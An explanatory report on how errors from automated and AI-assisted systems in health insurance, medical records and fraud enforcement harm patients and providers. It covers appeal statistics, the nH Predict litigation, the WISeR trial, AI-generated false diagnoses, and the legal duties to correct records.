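None of these rates measures how often plans are wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. At the average rates, plans deny 120 of every 1,000 requests for a nursing facility. Patients or providers appeal about 22 of those denials and the plans overturn about 21, while the other 98 are not reviewed on appeal.

Suppose that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. If a share *e* of the untested denials was also wrong, the number of wrong denials is about

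21 + 98*e*.

If people appealed every wrong denial and hardly any others, *e* is zero and plans wrongly refused about 21 patients in 1,000. If half the untested denials were wrong, *e* is 50% and the figure is 70. If people who appealed had no better cases than people who didn't, *e* is 95% and the figure is about 114. The share of denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from about one in six to nearly all, and the appeal data cannot narrow that range.

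The value is probably somewhere in between. A hospital's discharge staff will not take the time to appeal a case they expect to lose, which makes the appealed cases stronger. But a patient may also fail to appeal because she is confused, has no family nearby or cannot wait, none of which makes the refusal of her care more likely to be right. The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* reports that callers to the center's helpline often do not know how to start an appeal.

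### Missing documents

Insurers often say that appeals succeed because they include a document that was missing from the first request. If so, both the refusal and the later approval were correct on the evidence the plan had at the time. KFF accepts this as a possible explanation, and NAIC, the state insurance regulators' association, notes that patients and providers may add information when they appeal.

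The inspector general's 2022 report offers a partial test. The inspector general's office drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed, and removed the ineligible cases. Coding experts and physicians reviewed the rest and estimated that 13% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Missing paperwork cannot explain some of these denials, because the plan had asked for documents that the physicians considered unnecessary or that it already held. For example, one plan refused a patient Botox for a bladder condition, saying it lacked records of earlier treatment that were in the original request.

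The same estimate helps the insurers, because it means that about 87% of the denied requests did not meet Medicare's rules on the evidence in the file. The remaining 13% or so is lower than the 17% of nursing facility denials that plans overturned in June 2024 through appeals alone. The difference may be because plans wrongly refuse nursing facility care more often than other care, because some of the overturned denials were correct until a new document arrived, or both.

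A plan may also have its own reasons to concede. If it refuses again and loses at the automatic independent review, its star rating, the quality score that Medicare publishes, can fall. If few patients appeal, it may be cheaper to approve the care for those who do. KFF suggests this as another explanation for the 95%. It would help explain why overturn rates are lower in Medicaid and the marketplaces, which have no automatic outside review. Missing documents would not obviously produce that gap, since clinics can leave them out with any insurer.

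Someone has to read the 2024 files to settle the question. The HHS inspector general plans to do so for a sample of post-acute cases in *Medicare Advantage Organizations’ Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care*, which is scheduled for completion in the 2028 fiscal year. UnitedHealth published its own audit in November 2026, but Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that it examined how the insurer writes its medical policies, not how it applies them.

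Even if the insurers are largely right and the hospital is partly to blame, the patient has still waited for a page that a phone call might have obtained.

### What waiting does to patients

Patients who appealed a nursing facility denial waited six days on average for a decision, and 17% waited ten days or more. Most wait in hospital. The inspector general warned that extra hospital days raise the risk of infections and falls, according to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026). In a letter to the inspector general, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) said that insurers' practices had in some cases caused "direct and irreversible harm". Hospitals lose money on these delays, so the claim needs support from clinical research.

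*Effect of 10 Days of Bed Rest on Skeletal Muscle in Healthy Older Adults* (Kortebein et al., 2007) reports that 12 volunteers lost nearly a kilogram of lean tissue from their legs, and much of their strength, after ten days in bed. A patient waiting in the hospital for an appeal should lose less, because she can usually get up and may have some therapy. But she is also older and sicker than the volunteers, who were healthy and about 67 on average.

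The closest test of a refusal compares patients who go from hospital to a nursing facility with patients who go home with visiting nurses. Healthier patients tend to go home, so *Patient Outcomes After Hospital Discharge to Home With Home Health Care vs to a Skilled Nursing Facility* (Werner, Coe and colleagues, 2019) used distance to make the comparison fairer. Patients who live much nearer to a nursing facility than to a home-care agency are more likely to enter the facility, for reasons that should have little to do with their health. Among more than 17 million hospital stays in traditional Medicare, going home raised the 30-day readmission rate by 5.6 percentage points, or about one extra readmission for every 18 patients. It did not significantly change deaths or how well patients could look after themselves, and it cost Medicare less.

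These results partly support the plans. For patients who could reasonably go to either place, a refusal seems to do modest harm on average. But the method provides little evidence about patients who plainly need a facility, because they would go to one however far away it was. These patients are also the ones a wrongful refusal is most likely to hurt.

Myers, Farboodi and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Access to Prescribed PCSK9 Inhibitors on Cardiovascular Outcomes*, followed people whose doctors had prescribed a costly injection to lower cholesterol. Those whose insurers rejected the prescription had about 10% more heart attacks, strokes and similar events than those whose insurers paid. The researchers adjusted for known differences between the groups, but patients whose prescriptions were approved may also have had more persistent doctors or better insurance. Hanna, King and colleagues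 (2020), in *Mortality Due to Cancer Treatment Delay*, pooled earlier research and found that each four-week delay to cancer surgery was associated with a 6% to 8% higher risk of death. Few of those delays came from insurers, but there is no reason to think a tumour would grow more slowly during a delay that an insurer caused.

### nH Predict in court

A plan can also approve care and then stop it too soon. The best-known dispute is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which two families brought in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

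The families blame naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age and physical abilities with a database of about six million earlier patients, and uses the most similar ones to estimate how many days of care the patient will need. This estimate can be accurate on average and still be a bad limit on care. If it gives the typical stay for similar patients, about half of them will need longer, and cutting everyone off at the estimate will be wrong for most of that half.

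The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used the estimate as a limit in place of doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide to planning care and that the company does not use it to make coverage decisions. The advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents show naviHealth wanted staff in 2023 to keep stays within 1% of the projected days, and that those who missed the target risked discipline. For a projected stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for anyone's judgement. If it applied to the average of many patients, staff could give one patient more time only by giving others less.

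The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" also comes from the complaint. The figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, that would be two appeals and, on average, 1.8 reversals, with the other 998 denials unchallenged. The figure is therefore almost no evidence of how often the algorithm's estimates were wrong. It is even weaker evidence if, as the families argue, UnitedHealth counted on patients not appealing, because an insurer with that strategy would have good reason to give in to the few who did.

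No court has ruled on whether the tool caused wrongful denials. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but he let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its own contract, since its plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The families can pursue this claim without proving that Medicare's rules entitled each patient to more days. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over information on how it built nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors. By the autumn the families were seeking to represent a class of other patients, and the judge had not decided whether they could.

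If the plaintiffs win, damages will be easiest to calculate for people with receipts. The families in the named cases paid about $220,000 in total. A patient who went home the day coverage stopped and never walked properly again may have paid nothing, so she has less evidence of her loss even though it is greater.

### Prior authorisation in traditional Medicare

Patients in traditional Medicare largely avoided these delays until January 2026, when CMS began a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The trial runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as spinal injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. In each state, a technology company reviews requests for approval with the help of AI. A provider can skip the request and give the treatment,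 but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

CMS pays these companies a share of the spending that their reviews avert, adjusted for the quality of their work, so a company earns money only from refusals that hold. CMS can reduce the incentive to refuse by auditing decisions and cutting payments for poor ones. But if a patient gives up because the process is slow, the treatment she didn't get may look like averted waste.

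Early reports describe considerable delays, although CMS promised rulings within 72 hours. Nearly 100 patients in the University of Washington's medical system were waiting for spinal injections because of the trial, according to an April Senate office report cited in CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. A New Jersey doctor said that one of her patients had already gone to hospital for more expensive care by the time the approval arrived. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, spent ten hours on the road over two trips for one injection. His clinic wanted him to make a third trip to fill in another form, but he has not done so.

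Providers have also waited for payment. Medicare should pay a clean claim within 15 days, but a radiologist in Tulsa reported delays of six to eight weeks. An executive at Zyter, the company for Arizona, acknowledged a backlog going back to January. Providers can recover most of these losses once they are paid, but Curry cannot recover the hours spent on the road.

The approval figures are hard to compare. Humata Health, the company for Oklahoma, says its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data supports approval. That figure excludes every case where the company thinks the data doesn't support approval. In Washington, one contractor had approved 47% of the requests it had ruled on by 30 March, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, whose publisher wants CMS to end the trial. Both figures could describe the same system. If the data supported approval in 53% of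 cases and the software instantly approved 88% of those, it would instantly approve 47% of the total. An approval rate of 47% could mean that about half the requests were wasteful, as CMS suspected, or that the software and its reviewers were refusing requests they should have approved.

Some refusals look like mistakes. The Tulsa radiologist had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the refusal cited numbness. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect AI invented or garbled these details. The companies say people make the final decisions, and Humata's chief executive said he had not heard of any such errors. A tired human reviewer can make the same mistakes, so the letters alone do not show what went wrong. Whatever the cause, these refusals are easy to overturn, but the patient remains in pain until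 that happens.

### Medicaid coverage that ended by mistake

A refusal usually concerns one treatment, but a person who loses coverage can lose access to all treatments at once. States must check regularly whether people on Medicaid still qualify. They suspended most removals during the pandemic and started again in the spring of 2023. Federal rules require a state to try an automatic renewal first, using information such as wage records, and to send a form only if that fails. The state must do this separately for each person, because family members can qualify under different limits. Children can qualify at household incomes too high for their parents.

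Many states had programmed their systems to renew coverage automatically only if everyone in the household could be renewed that way. Suppose a mother's pay has risen above the limit for adults but remains well below the limit for her son. The state's records are enough to renew him automatically, but because the system cannot renew them both, it sends the family a form and ends coverage for both if she does not return it. She may well ignore the form because she knows she earns too much.

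This was a fixed rule, so it produced the same error for every such family. In August 2023 CMS told all states to check for the error. By 21 September, 29 states and the District of Columbia had reported it, and CMS announced that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would get their coverage back. CMS also told the states to stop removing people in this way until they had fixed their systems.

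The states restored coverage from the date it had ended, which undoes much of the harm. If the boy had gone to hospital in between, Medicaid could pay the bill, and a provider that had already charged his mother could refund her and bill the state. Someone still has to find the bill and send it to Medicaid, and a debt collector may have called by then. Backdated coverage does not help with care that patients went without. If his mother left an asthma inhaler at the pharmacy because she could not afford it, and he then had an attack, Medicaid has no bill to pay, and his restored record will list him as insured that day.

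Medicaid also backdates coverage for new applicants. For applications made through 2026, it can pay for care in the three months before the month of application if the person would have qualified then, although some states have permission to offer less. For applications from 1 January 2027, the 2025 budget law shortens this period to one month for adults who qualify through the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid and two months for most other people.

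The change affects people who apply again without ever learning that the state made an error. A state that admits an error can still correct it fully. Suppose the boy loses coverage at the end of March, goes to hospital in April, and his mother applies for him in July. Three months of backdating would cover the hospital bill, but two months would go back only to May, so she would owe all of it. From 2027 the same law also requires states to check expansion adults every six months instead of every year, which doubles how often a faulty system could wrongly remove them.

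### Keeping benefits during a dispute

If late payment cannot restore what someone loses, one answer is to keep paying until the dispute is over. The U.S. Supreme Court took this approach to welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City had been stopping people's payments after a week's notice and a chance to object in writing. They could have a hearing after the payments stopped, and the city would pay what it owed them if they won. The Court held that the city had to offer the hearing before it stopped the payments.

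The Court argued that people who met the legal conditions for welfare had a right to it, so the Constitution required a fair procedure before the government took it away. It reasoned that someone wrongly cut off loses "the very means by which to live while he waits", and that paying the arrears later cannot feed him during the wait. It considered written objections a poor safeguard, since many recipients could not write well and a dispute might depend on whether a witness was telling the truth. It judged that the interest in avoiding these harms outweighed the expense of paying people for a little longer.

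The Court admitted that this last step was weak because the government would probably never recover payments to people who turned out to be ineligible. Justice Hugo Black predicted in his dissent that if officials could not easily stop a benefit, they would investigate exhaustively before granting it, and people in need would wait longer to receive it.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court declined to extend the rule to disability benefits. George Eldridge's payments had stopped after officials concluded from medical reports that he could work. The Court set out three things to weigh: the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. It thought that disabled workers were less likely than welfare recipients to be destitute, because the benefit did not depend on need,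 and that doctors' reports left less room for error than disputes about conduct. Eldridge could therefore wait for his hearing and collect back payments if he won. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the family had meanwhile lost their home and furniture and were all sleeping in one bed.

The Court in *Mathews* also considered how often officials reversed decisions, which was 58.6% of those taken to a hearing but only 3.3% of all decisions. It trusted neither number, partly because claimants could add new evidence during the process. Half a century later, the same two problems arise in the dispute about nursing facility denials, where the reversal rate depends on which decisions are counted and may reflect new evidence.

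Medical care fits neither case closely. Stopping a patient's therapy can cause harm that back payments will not repair, even if she is well off, which favours continuing the therapy. But the evidence is mostly medical records, which the Court in *Mathews* thought reviewers could judge on paper. That view is harder to accept when the record is a software summary that has left out the words "before the fall".

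The cost of continuing care during appeals depends heavily on how many appeals have merit. Suppose a day in a nursing facility costs a plan $600 and an appeal takes six days, so that continuing care costs $3,600 per appeal. If half the appeals succeed, the plan spends $3,600 on patients who should have left for each patient it rightly protects. That figure is about $190 if 95% succeed and $32,400 if 10% succeed. But the success rate would not stay the same, because guaranteeing six more days of care gives people with weak cases a good reason to appeal.

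Current rules divide these costs differently. A person on Medicaid who asks for a hearing before a cut takes effect can generally keep her benefits until the decision, though the state may ask for the money back if she loses. Congress later gave people on disability benefits a similar choice. In Medicare Advantage, a patient whose nursing facility coverage is due to end on Friday can appeal by noon on Thursday to an independent reviewer, who normally rules within a day or two. If the patient wins, coverage continues, but if she loses, she owes for any days she stayed after the date the plan set for coverage to end. The quick ruling keeps this risk small, though a family on a tight budget may still take her home on Friday.

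These rules don't help someone waiting for a first approval, because she has no existing benefit to continue. In *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance v. Sullivan* (1999), the Supreme Court held that injured workers in Pennsylvania had no constitutional right to payment for a treatment until someone had established that it was reasonable and necessary. It also held that private insurers who withheld payment during a review were not acting for the state, so the Constitution did not bind them. A hospital patient whose plan has refused to cover a nursing facility is in much the same position. She can ask for an urgent appeal, which the plan must decide within 72 hours.

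## Medical records and reports to regulators

A false diagnosis is harder to reverse than a health plan's refusal. The plan keeps the official version of its refusal and can overturn it in one place, but the diagnosis, like the faulty summary of the therapist's notes, is also in files that its author cannot edit.

Sending out a corrected record may not remove the error from other providers' records. Suppose a hospital's discharge summary wrongly lists diabetes, and the hospital sends a new summary without it. The omission doesn't show that the diagnosis was withdrawn, since the hospital may just have had no reason to mention it this time. If the family doctor's software only adds incoming diagnoses to an existing list, the diabetes stays on the list unless the new summary states that it was a mistake. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, has an "entered in error" status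 for this, but faxes and scanned letters do not. The doctor's next referral may also carry the diagnosis back to the hospital, where someone adds it to the record again.

### One false diagnosis in five files

Suppose the woman with the broken hip told a nurse that her sister had diabetes, and the hospital's software wrote in the discharge summary that the woman herself had it. Her family doctor's office imports the summary. The doctor's system finds no diabetic eye test on file and drafts a referral, which the doctor signs. The eye clinic adds her to its yearly screening list and sends an invitation. She goes, assuming everyone her age gets the test. The clinic bills her Medicare Advantage plan with a diabetes code, and the plan reports the diagnosis to CMS, which pays plans more for members with costly conditions.

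| File | What its holder must do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's discharge summary | Mark the diagnosis as an error and tell those who received it | The original wording, which the hospital keeps for audit |
| Family doctor's record | Mark the entry as an error and look for drugs or tests that followed from it | Side effects of any treatment |
| Referral at the eye clinic | Cancel it, or correct the clinic's notes if she has already attended | The visit |
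| Screening invitation | Withdraw it and take her off the yearly list | Worry, if she read it |
| Insurer's file | Process the clinic's replacement claim, withdraw the diagnosis from the data sent to CMS and repay any extra money | Decisions that used the diagnosis |

Each holder also has to choose the right correction. A code for diabetes "in remission" would be wrong, because it means she once had the disease, and people in remission still need the eye test. Deleting every trace would also be a problem, because a doctor who reads her file next year may want to know why she had the test.

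The insurer is probably the least likely to correct its file without being asked, because the false diabetes diagnosis may raise the plan's income. A correction could also leave the patient with a bill for an eye examination she never needed. Traditional Medicare covers a yearly eye examination for people with diabetes but generally not a routine one. If her plan has the same limit, it would no longer have a reason to cover the examination once the diagnosis is removed.

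Linking software systems can introduce new errors. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites research on medical AI agents that rarely invented information when they worked alone. They did so at rates approaching 14% when linked in a pipeline, because later agents had to build on the mistakes of earlier ones.

### The QRISK2 heart-risk score

In Britain, a software error gave patients wrong QRISK2 scores for about seven years. QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and family doctors (GPs) use it to decide whether to suggest a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The company TPP had built the calculator into SystmOne, its records system for GP practices. In April 2016 TPP found that it could give wrong scores when it took a patient's details from the record. According to Digital Health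 News' *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that some clinical codes were missing and that others had been mistranslated between two coding systems. A GP who cleared the form and typed in the details by hand got the right score.

The fault may have affected scores as far back as 2009. TPP put the number of patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, had the tool switched off. TPP had fixed it by 9 June.

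Pulse's *In full* reprints a letter from NHS England, which oversees England's health service, asking GPs to review their patients in order of risk. The order followed the two risk scores at which national guidance had recommended statins, 20% until 2014 and 10% since.

1. People not on statins whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, or who had a condition that calls for statins whatever the score.
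2. People not on statins whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%.
3. People on statins whose score had fallen from 10% or more to below 10%.
4. People with high blood pressure but no drugs for it, whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more.

The letter also covered patients who had moved to a practice with different software. The national health data centre would trace them and send their new GPs both the old score and the new one. This was feasible because each patient in England has a single NHS number and is usually registered with one practice. American hospitals, doctors and insurers have no shared patient number, so copies of the false diabetes diagnosis were harder to trace.

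Even so, the new scores could not show what patients should have been told in 2009. TPP calculated them from the latest data, so a rise from 8% to 12% might have come from the error or from the patient being seven years older. For people already on statins, the drug had lowered their cholesterol and therefore their score. NHS England suggested that GPs tell these patients that nobody knew their correct "untreated" score, and let them choose whether to stay on the drug or try stopping it.

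The MHRA (2016) judged that the overall risk to patients was low. TPP said that most errors were too small to change treatment and that GPs would need to see only a "handful" of patients again. If that meant five per practice, the total would be 13,000 people. The MHRA and TPP made these predictions before GPs had finished their reviews.

Harm of this kind is hard to identify, even afterwards. Suppose 1,000 people went without a statin because their risk was scored at 9% when it was really 12%. About 120 of them would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. If statins would have prevented a quarter of these, the error led to 30 heart attacks or strokes, but no doctor could tell which 30. TPP agreed to consider compensating the practices for their extra work, but the letter contains no mention of compensation for patients.

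### False entries from AI summaries

A false entry in 2025 came to light sooner because it led to a letter. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a healthy Londoner in his mid-twenties was invited to diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. He decided the letter was a clerical mistake, but at a routine blood test the next day, the nurse questioned the diagnosis. They looked at his record together and found summaries written by AI.

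Annie, a tool made by Anima Health that summarises incoming documents for GP practices, produced a false summary for one patient. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary described chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, with doses of drugs he was not taking. It gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, said an employee had spotted the mistake but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. He called it a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS employee replied that such slips are fairly inevitable if the software produces completely inaccurate summaries. The second view seems more accurate, because saving the original version would have done no harm if the summary had been right.

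The only harm the man described was a brief worry. But he was young and well, and he was about to see a nurse. Heart disease and diabetes would have looked ordinary in the record of a 75-year-old who often goes to hospital. Nolan gives no date for the hospital visit, so it is unclear how long the entry had been on file. It is also unclear whether the practice told the screening service.

*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a 2026 case from Australia in which the patient was again the one who found the error. Rebecca Green had surgery for kidney stones in March and then read her urologist's letter to her family doctor. It said that she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, and suggested that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. The urologist had used an AI scribe, software that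 listens to an appointment and writes it up.

The urologist apologised and corrected the letter but could not find out how the mention of mushrooms got into it. Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury at the time and feared that a record of illegal drug use would damage her case. Gefen does not report that it did. But if the insurer had already seen the letter, correcting the family doctor's copy would not have helped her much.

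Patients in England have found similar mistakes. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes a health professional who noticed a wrong diagnosis in an AI summary of her own appointment. Staff told her it was a typo. Healthwatch, which represents patients, collected 44 accounts of scribes from volunteers. Some are about consent, and one praises a letter for being more accurate than earlier ones, so the accounts cannot show how common errors are. Healthwatch also says it is unclear whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians writing their own notes. Records had errors without scribes too. In a Healthwatch survey reported by Pharmacy Business, 23% of adults had noticed errors or gaps in theirs.

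Patients are much less likely to notice an error that stops a letter from coming. In July 2025 health authorities wrote to 337 English GP practices about 57,000 records that might contain wrong vaccination codes, mostly for a respiratory virus that can be dangerous in old age. Some unvaccinated patients were listed as vaccinated, so they would get no reminder. *Thousands of patient records reviewed after GP coding errors* (Digital Health News, 2025) reports that the wrong codes entered the records when practices sent invitations through software from Accurx, which denied a technical fault. The health secretary said there was "currently no evidence" of harm, and the patients had already received a first invitation. *Diabetic eye screening*, an official collection of past incidents, describes an audit that found a person whom staff had wrongly listed as unable to perceive light and therefore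 ineligible for screening.

### Who has to be told

In the United States, the amendment rule in the federal health privacy regulations (45 CFR 164.526) starts with a request from the patient. The hospital has 60 days to act, or 90 if it explains the delay in writing. If it agrees that the record is wrong, it must identify the affected entries and attach or link the correction. It must then make reasonable efforts to inform two groups:

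- people the patient names as having received the information and needing the correction;
- people the hospital knows to have the information, who may have relied on it or could foreseeably rely on it to her detriment.

The second group includes recipients the patient has never heard of, such as a contractor that handles records for her plan. Another provider or health plan that receives the notice must also amend its records. This duty does not extend to life insurers or workers' compensation insurers, so an American patient in Green's position could have the hospital inform her insurer but could not use the rule to make the insurer change its file.

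The woman with the false diabetes diagnosis should send her request to the hospital. The eye clinic may refuse a request to correct information it did not create, unless she has reason to believe that the hospital can no longer act. The hospital can also refuse if it decides that its entry is accurate. She can then submit a statement of disagreement, which the hospital must include, or accurately summarise, when it later discloses the disputed entry.

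The rule has two gaps that matter for software. It does not require a hospital that discovers an error itself to tell anyone, because the hospital has received no request. When there is a request, the hospital has to inform only the recipients it knows about. Another privacy rule makes hospitals keep an account of disclosures, but it exempts those made for treatment, payment and ordinary operations, such as the ones that passed on the diabetes diagnosis.

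Article 19 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires notice in more cases than the American rule does, and the UK kept the same duty after leaving the EU. An organisation that corrects personal data must tell everyone it gave the data to, even if nobody relied on the data or could be harmed as a result. It must also name those recipients if the person asks. It normally has one month to respond to a request for correction, or three for complex cases. Suppose the hospital had also given the woman's record to a university for a study of hip fractures. A European hospital would have to tell the university about the error, while an American one would have to do so only if she named the university or if the hospital could foresee that the university's reliance on the record would hurt her.

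The European trigger suits software errors better, because a sender seldom knows who has relied on a record. But Article 19 excuses an organisation from telling recipients if doing so is impossible or involves disproportionate effort, which is easier to argue the more widely software has spread a mistake. The article also refers to corrections made under the patient's right to correction, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers errors that an organisation finds itself. The organisation must still correct those errors under a separate duty to keep data accurate.

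Neither law requires recipients to review actions they took based on the wrong information. The eye clinic can remove the diabetes diagnosis from its notes without asking whether anyone changed the woman's medicines.

### Reports to regulators

Regulators also receive wrong information, and Article 19 does not always cover them, because European law does not count a public authority as a recipient if it obtains the data for a particular inquiry. In those cases, the damage depends largely on what the regulator does when it receives a report.

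| Report | First response | How to correct it | What the affected party can contest | What may remain after clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse-event report | The regulator files it and looks for patterns | Send a follow-up to the same case | A manufacturer can add its own analysis | Old versions in other people's data |
| Fraud referral | Investigators decide whether to pursue it | Send them the new facts | Usually nothing until they make a demand or bring a case | Legal costs and suspicion |
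| Credible allegation of fraud | CMS suspends payment | Persuade CMS to lift the suspension | The allegation, in a written rebuttal | Debts, and staff and patients who have left |

An adverse-event report is a notice to a regulator that a drug or device may have harmed someone. Suppose a hospital's software reads that a patient stopped her old tablets because of a rash, and wrongly reports that her new ones caused the rash. The hospital can send a correction, and the international electronic format for drug reports lets a sender void a case that was wrong from the start. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its drug reports every quarter, and a researcher who downloaded an earlier file still has the old version.

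One false report does little harm, because the FDA treats it as a suspicion, but software that repeats the mistake 500 times could make a safe drug look dangerous. Regulators still need early, uncertain reports. The MHRA received reports that one type of blood-test machine was giving high readings, which led doctors to diagnose diabetes or prediabetes in people who had neither. Pulse reports that NHS England later confirmed a recall of 55,000 people for new tests, and that some patients had been taking drugs they did not need.

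This system only partly covers AI scribes in England. Under MHRA guidance from August 2026, software that only transcribes speech is not a medical device, but software that suggests a diagnosis may be one, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. If a scribe is not a medical device, its maker does not have a device manufacturer's duty to report serious incidents. In the United States, the safety researcher Raj Ratwani says there is "currently no safeguard in place" to vet scribes federally, according to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026).

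A fraud referral is a request to investigate someone. If a plan's software reports a clinic for billing 30 hours of therapy in a day, and the plan then learns that three therapists shared one billing number, it can tell the investigators. But it cannot make them stop, and by then they may have found something else. The clinic may not know about the referral, and so cannot respond, until it receives a request for records or a demand for money. Even then a case can take years. The government sued Vohra, the wound-care company, seven years after its subpoena.

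### Medicare payment suspensions

CMS can act on suspicion much sooner by withholding a provider's Medicare payments. It needs a credible allegation of fraud and must first consult the health department's inspector general, but it does not have to warn the provider or finish an investigation. The allegation can come from a hotline call or mining claims data. Under 42 CFR 405.370, an allegation is credible when it has "indicia of reliability", but the regulation doesn't set how accurate a data-mining program has to be.

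National Law Review's *Medicare Payment Suspensions Emerge as a Key Tool in Federal Anti-Fraud Efforts* reports that the federal government suspended payments to 447 hospices and 23 home health agencies in Southern California in spring 2026. A hospice cares for people whom doctors expect to live six months or less. The suspected fraud totaled about $600 million, an average of $1.3 million per provider. Duane Morris' *U.S. Government Puts Fraud And Abuse Focus On Hospice Care In California* (2026) reports that CMS relied in part on AI-assisted reviews of billing data. The law firm does not say how many of the 470 providers the software picked out, or how many of them investigators already suspected.

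There is a good argument for acting early. A sham hospice can spend or hide its Medicare income before anyone asks for it back, whereas money that CMS withholds is still there if the allegation proves false. National Law Review's *CMS Announces Wide-Ranging Fraud Crackdown* (2026) explains that officials want to replace "pay and chase", in which Medicare pays first and tries to recover the money later, with a system they call "detect and deploy". Hospice fraud is also a real threat, and in April 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of eight people in California over an alleged $50 million scheme that included hospices billing for patients who were not dying.

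The share of honest providers among those such a search flags depends on how common fraud is. Suppose software screens 1,000 hospices and flags 90% of the fraudulent ones and 5% of the honest ones. If 200 are fraudulent, it flags 180 of them and 40 honest ones, so 18% of those flagged are honest. If only 50 are fraudulent, it flags 45 of them and about 48 honest ones, so just over half are honest. The hospices in Los Angeles may be closer to the first case, but in a state with less fraud, a larger share of the hospices flagged by the same software would be honest.

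In a press release, Loving Hands Hospice (2026), a suspended provider in Los Angeles, describes how honest billing might look suspicious. A patient who improves may have to leave hospice care under Medicare's rules, and may come back when she declines again. She then appears in the data several times, much like a patient enrolled repeatedly for money. The press release does not show that this pattern caused the suspension or that the hospice's patients were eligible.

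A provider whose payments are suspended can send CMS a written rebuttal. The regulation allows at least 15 days, though Duane Morris warns that contractors may set a shorter deadline. CMS may then keep the suspension in place, and the provider cannot appeal that decision within Medicare (42 CFR 405.375). By contrast, Family Rehabilitation, the home-care agency in Texas, had two levels of appeal before recoupment could begin. CMS can also find good cause not to suspend payments, for example if a suspension would endanger patients' lives or health by taking away their access to care.

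CMS must review a fraud suspension every 180 days. It must normally end the suspension after 18 months without a resolution, but it can extend the suspension if the inspector general is considering penalties or the Justice Department asks it to. The withheld money goes first towards any overpayments CMS has found, and the provider receives what is left. A provider whose claims were all correct should therefore get all its money back.

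National Law Review's *Hospice Medicare Suspension or Medicaid Suspension?* (2026), which promotes a law firm that defends providers, claims that "far too many" suspensions are unwarranted, but gives no figures. An older case shows that clearing providers of fraud can do little to undo the effects of a suspension. In 2013 New Mexico stopped Medicaid payments to 15 mental health and addiction providers after an audit. The state's attorney general had cleared all of them of fraud by 2016, but several had already closed or handed over their patients to companies from Arizona.

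Loving Hands says it has paid for staff and care out of private funds since its suspension. It also says some hospices declined to take its patients because they feared attracting scrutiny. CMS could lift the suspension and release the money, but many of those patients are likely to die before the first 180-day review.

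## Which decisions need human review before they take effect

An honest hospice that loses its nurses and patients during a payment suspension does not get them back when CMS releases the money. The best time to find a mistaken suspension is before the payments stop, while CMS can still correct it alone. But there are too many automated decisions for a person to check each one before release. Spending ten minutes on each of the 52.8 million authorisation rulings that Medicare Advantage plans made in 2024 would take 8.8 million hours, or a year's work for about 4,400 people.

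### The argument for prior review

The case for reviewing a decision before release has four premises:

1. Some wrong decisions leave a residual loss.
2. Later correction cannot remove that loss.
3. A reviewer can prevent some of those errors.
4. A precaution is worth taking when the loss it prevents exceeds what it costs.

It follows that review should come before release whenever the loss it prevents exceeds its cost.

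There is plenty of evidence that some errors cause losses that remain after the decision is reversed. When New Mexico clinics closed during a suspension, being cleared by the attorney general did not lead them to reopen. But many errors can be corrected with almost no lasting loss. An insurer that overpays a large hospital by $640 can deduct the money from its next payment, so having a person check every such payment in advance would mostly waste time.

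A residual loss is the harm that later correction cannot remove, and its size depends on which corrections are available. A health plan that telephones the family within an hour of finding its mistake leaves less harm than one that sends a letter. Money spent on human review beforehand could therefore go to faster correction instead, and some plans might prevent more harm by finding their errors sooner.

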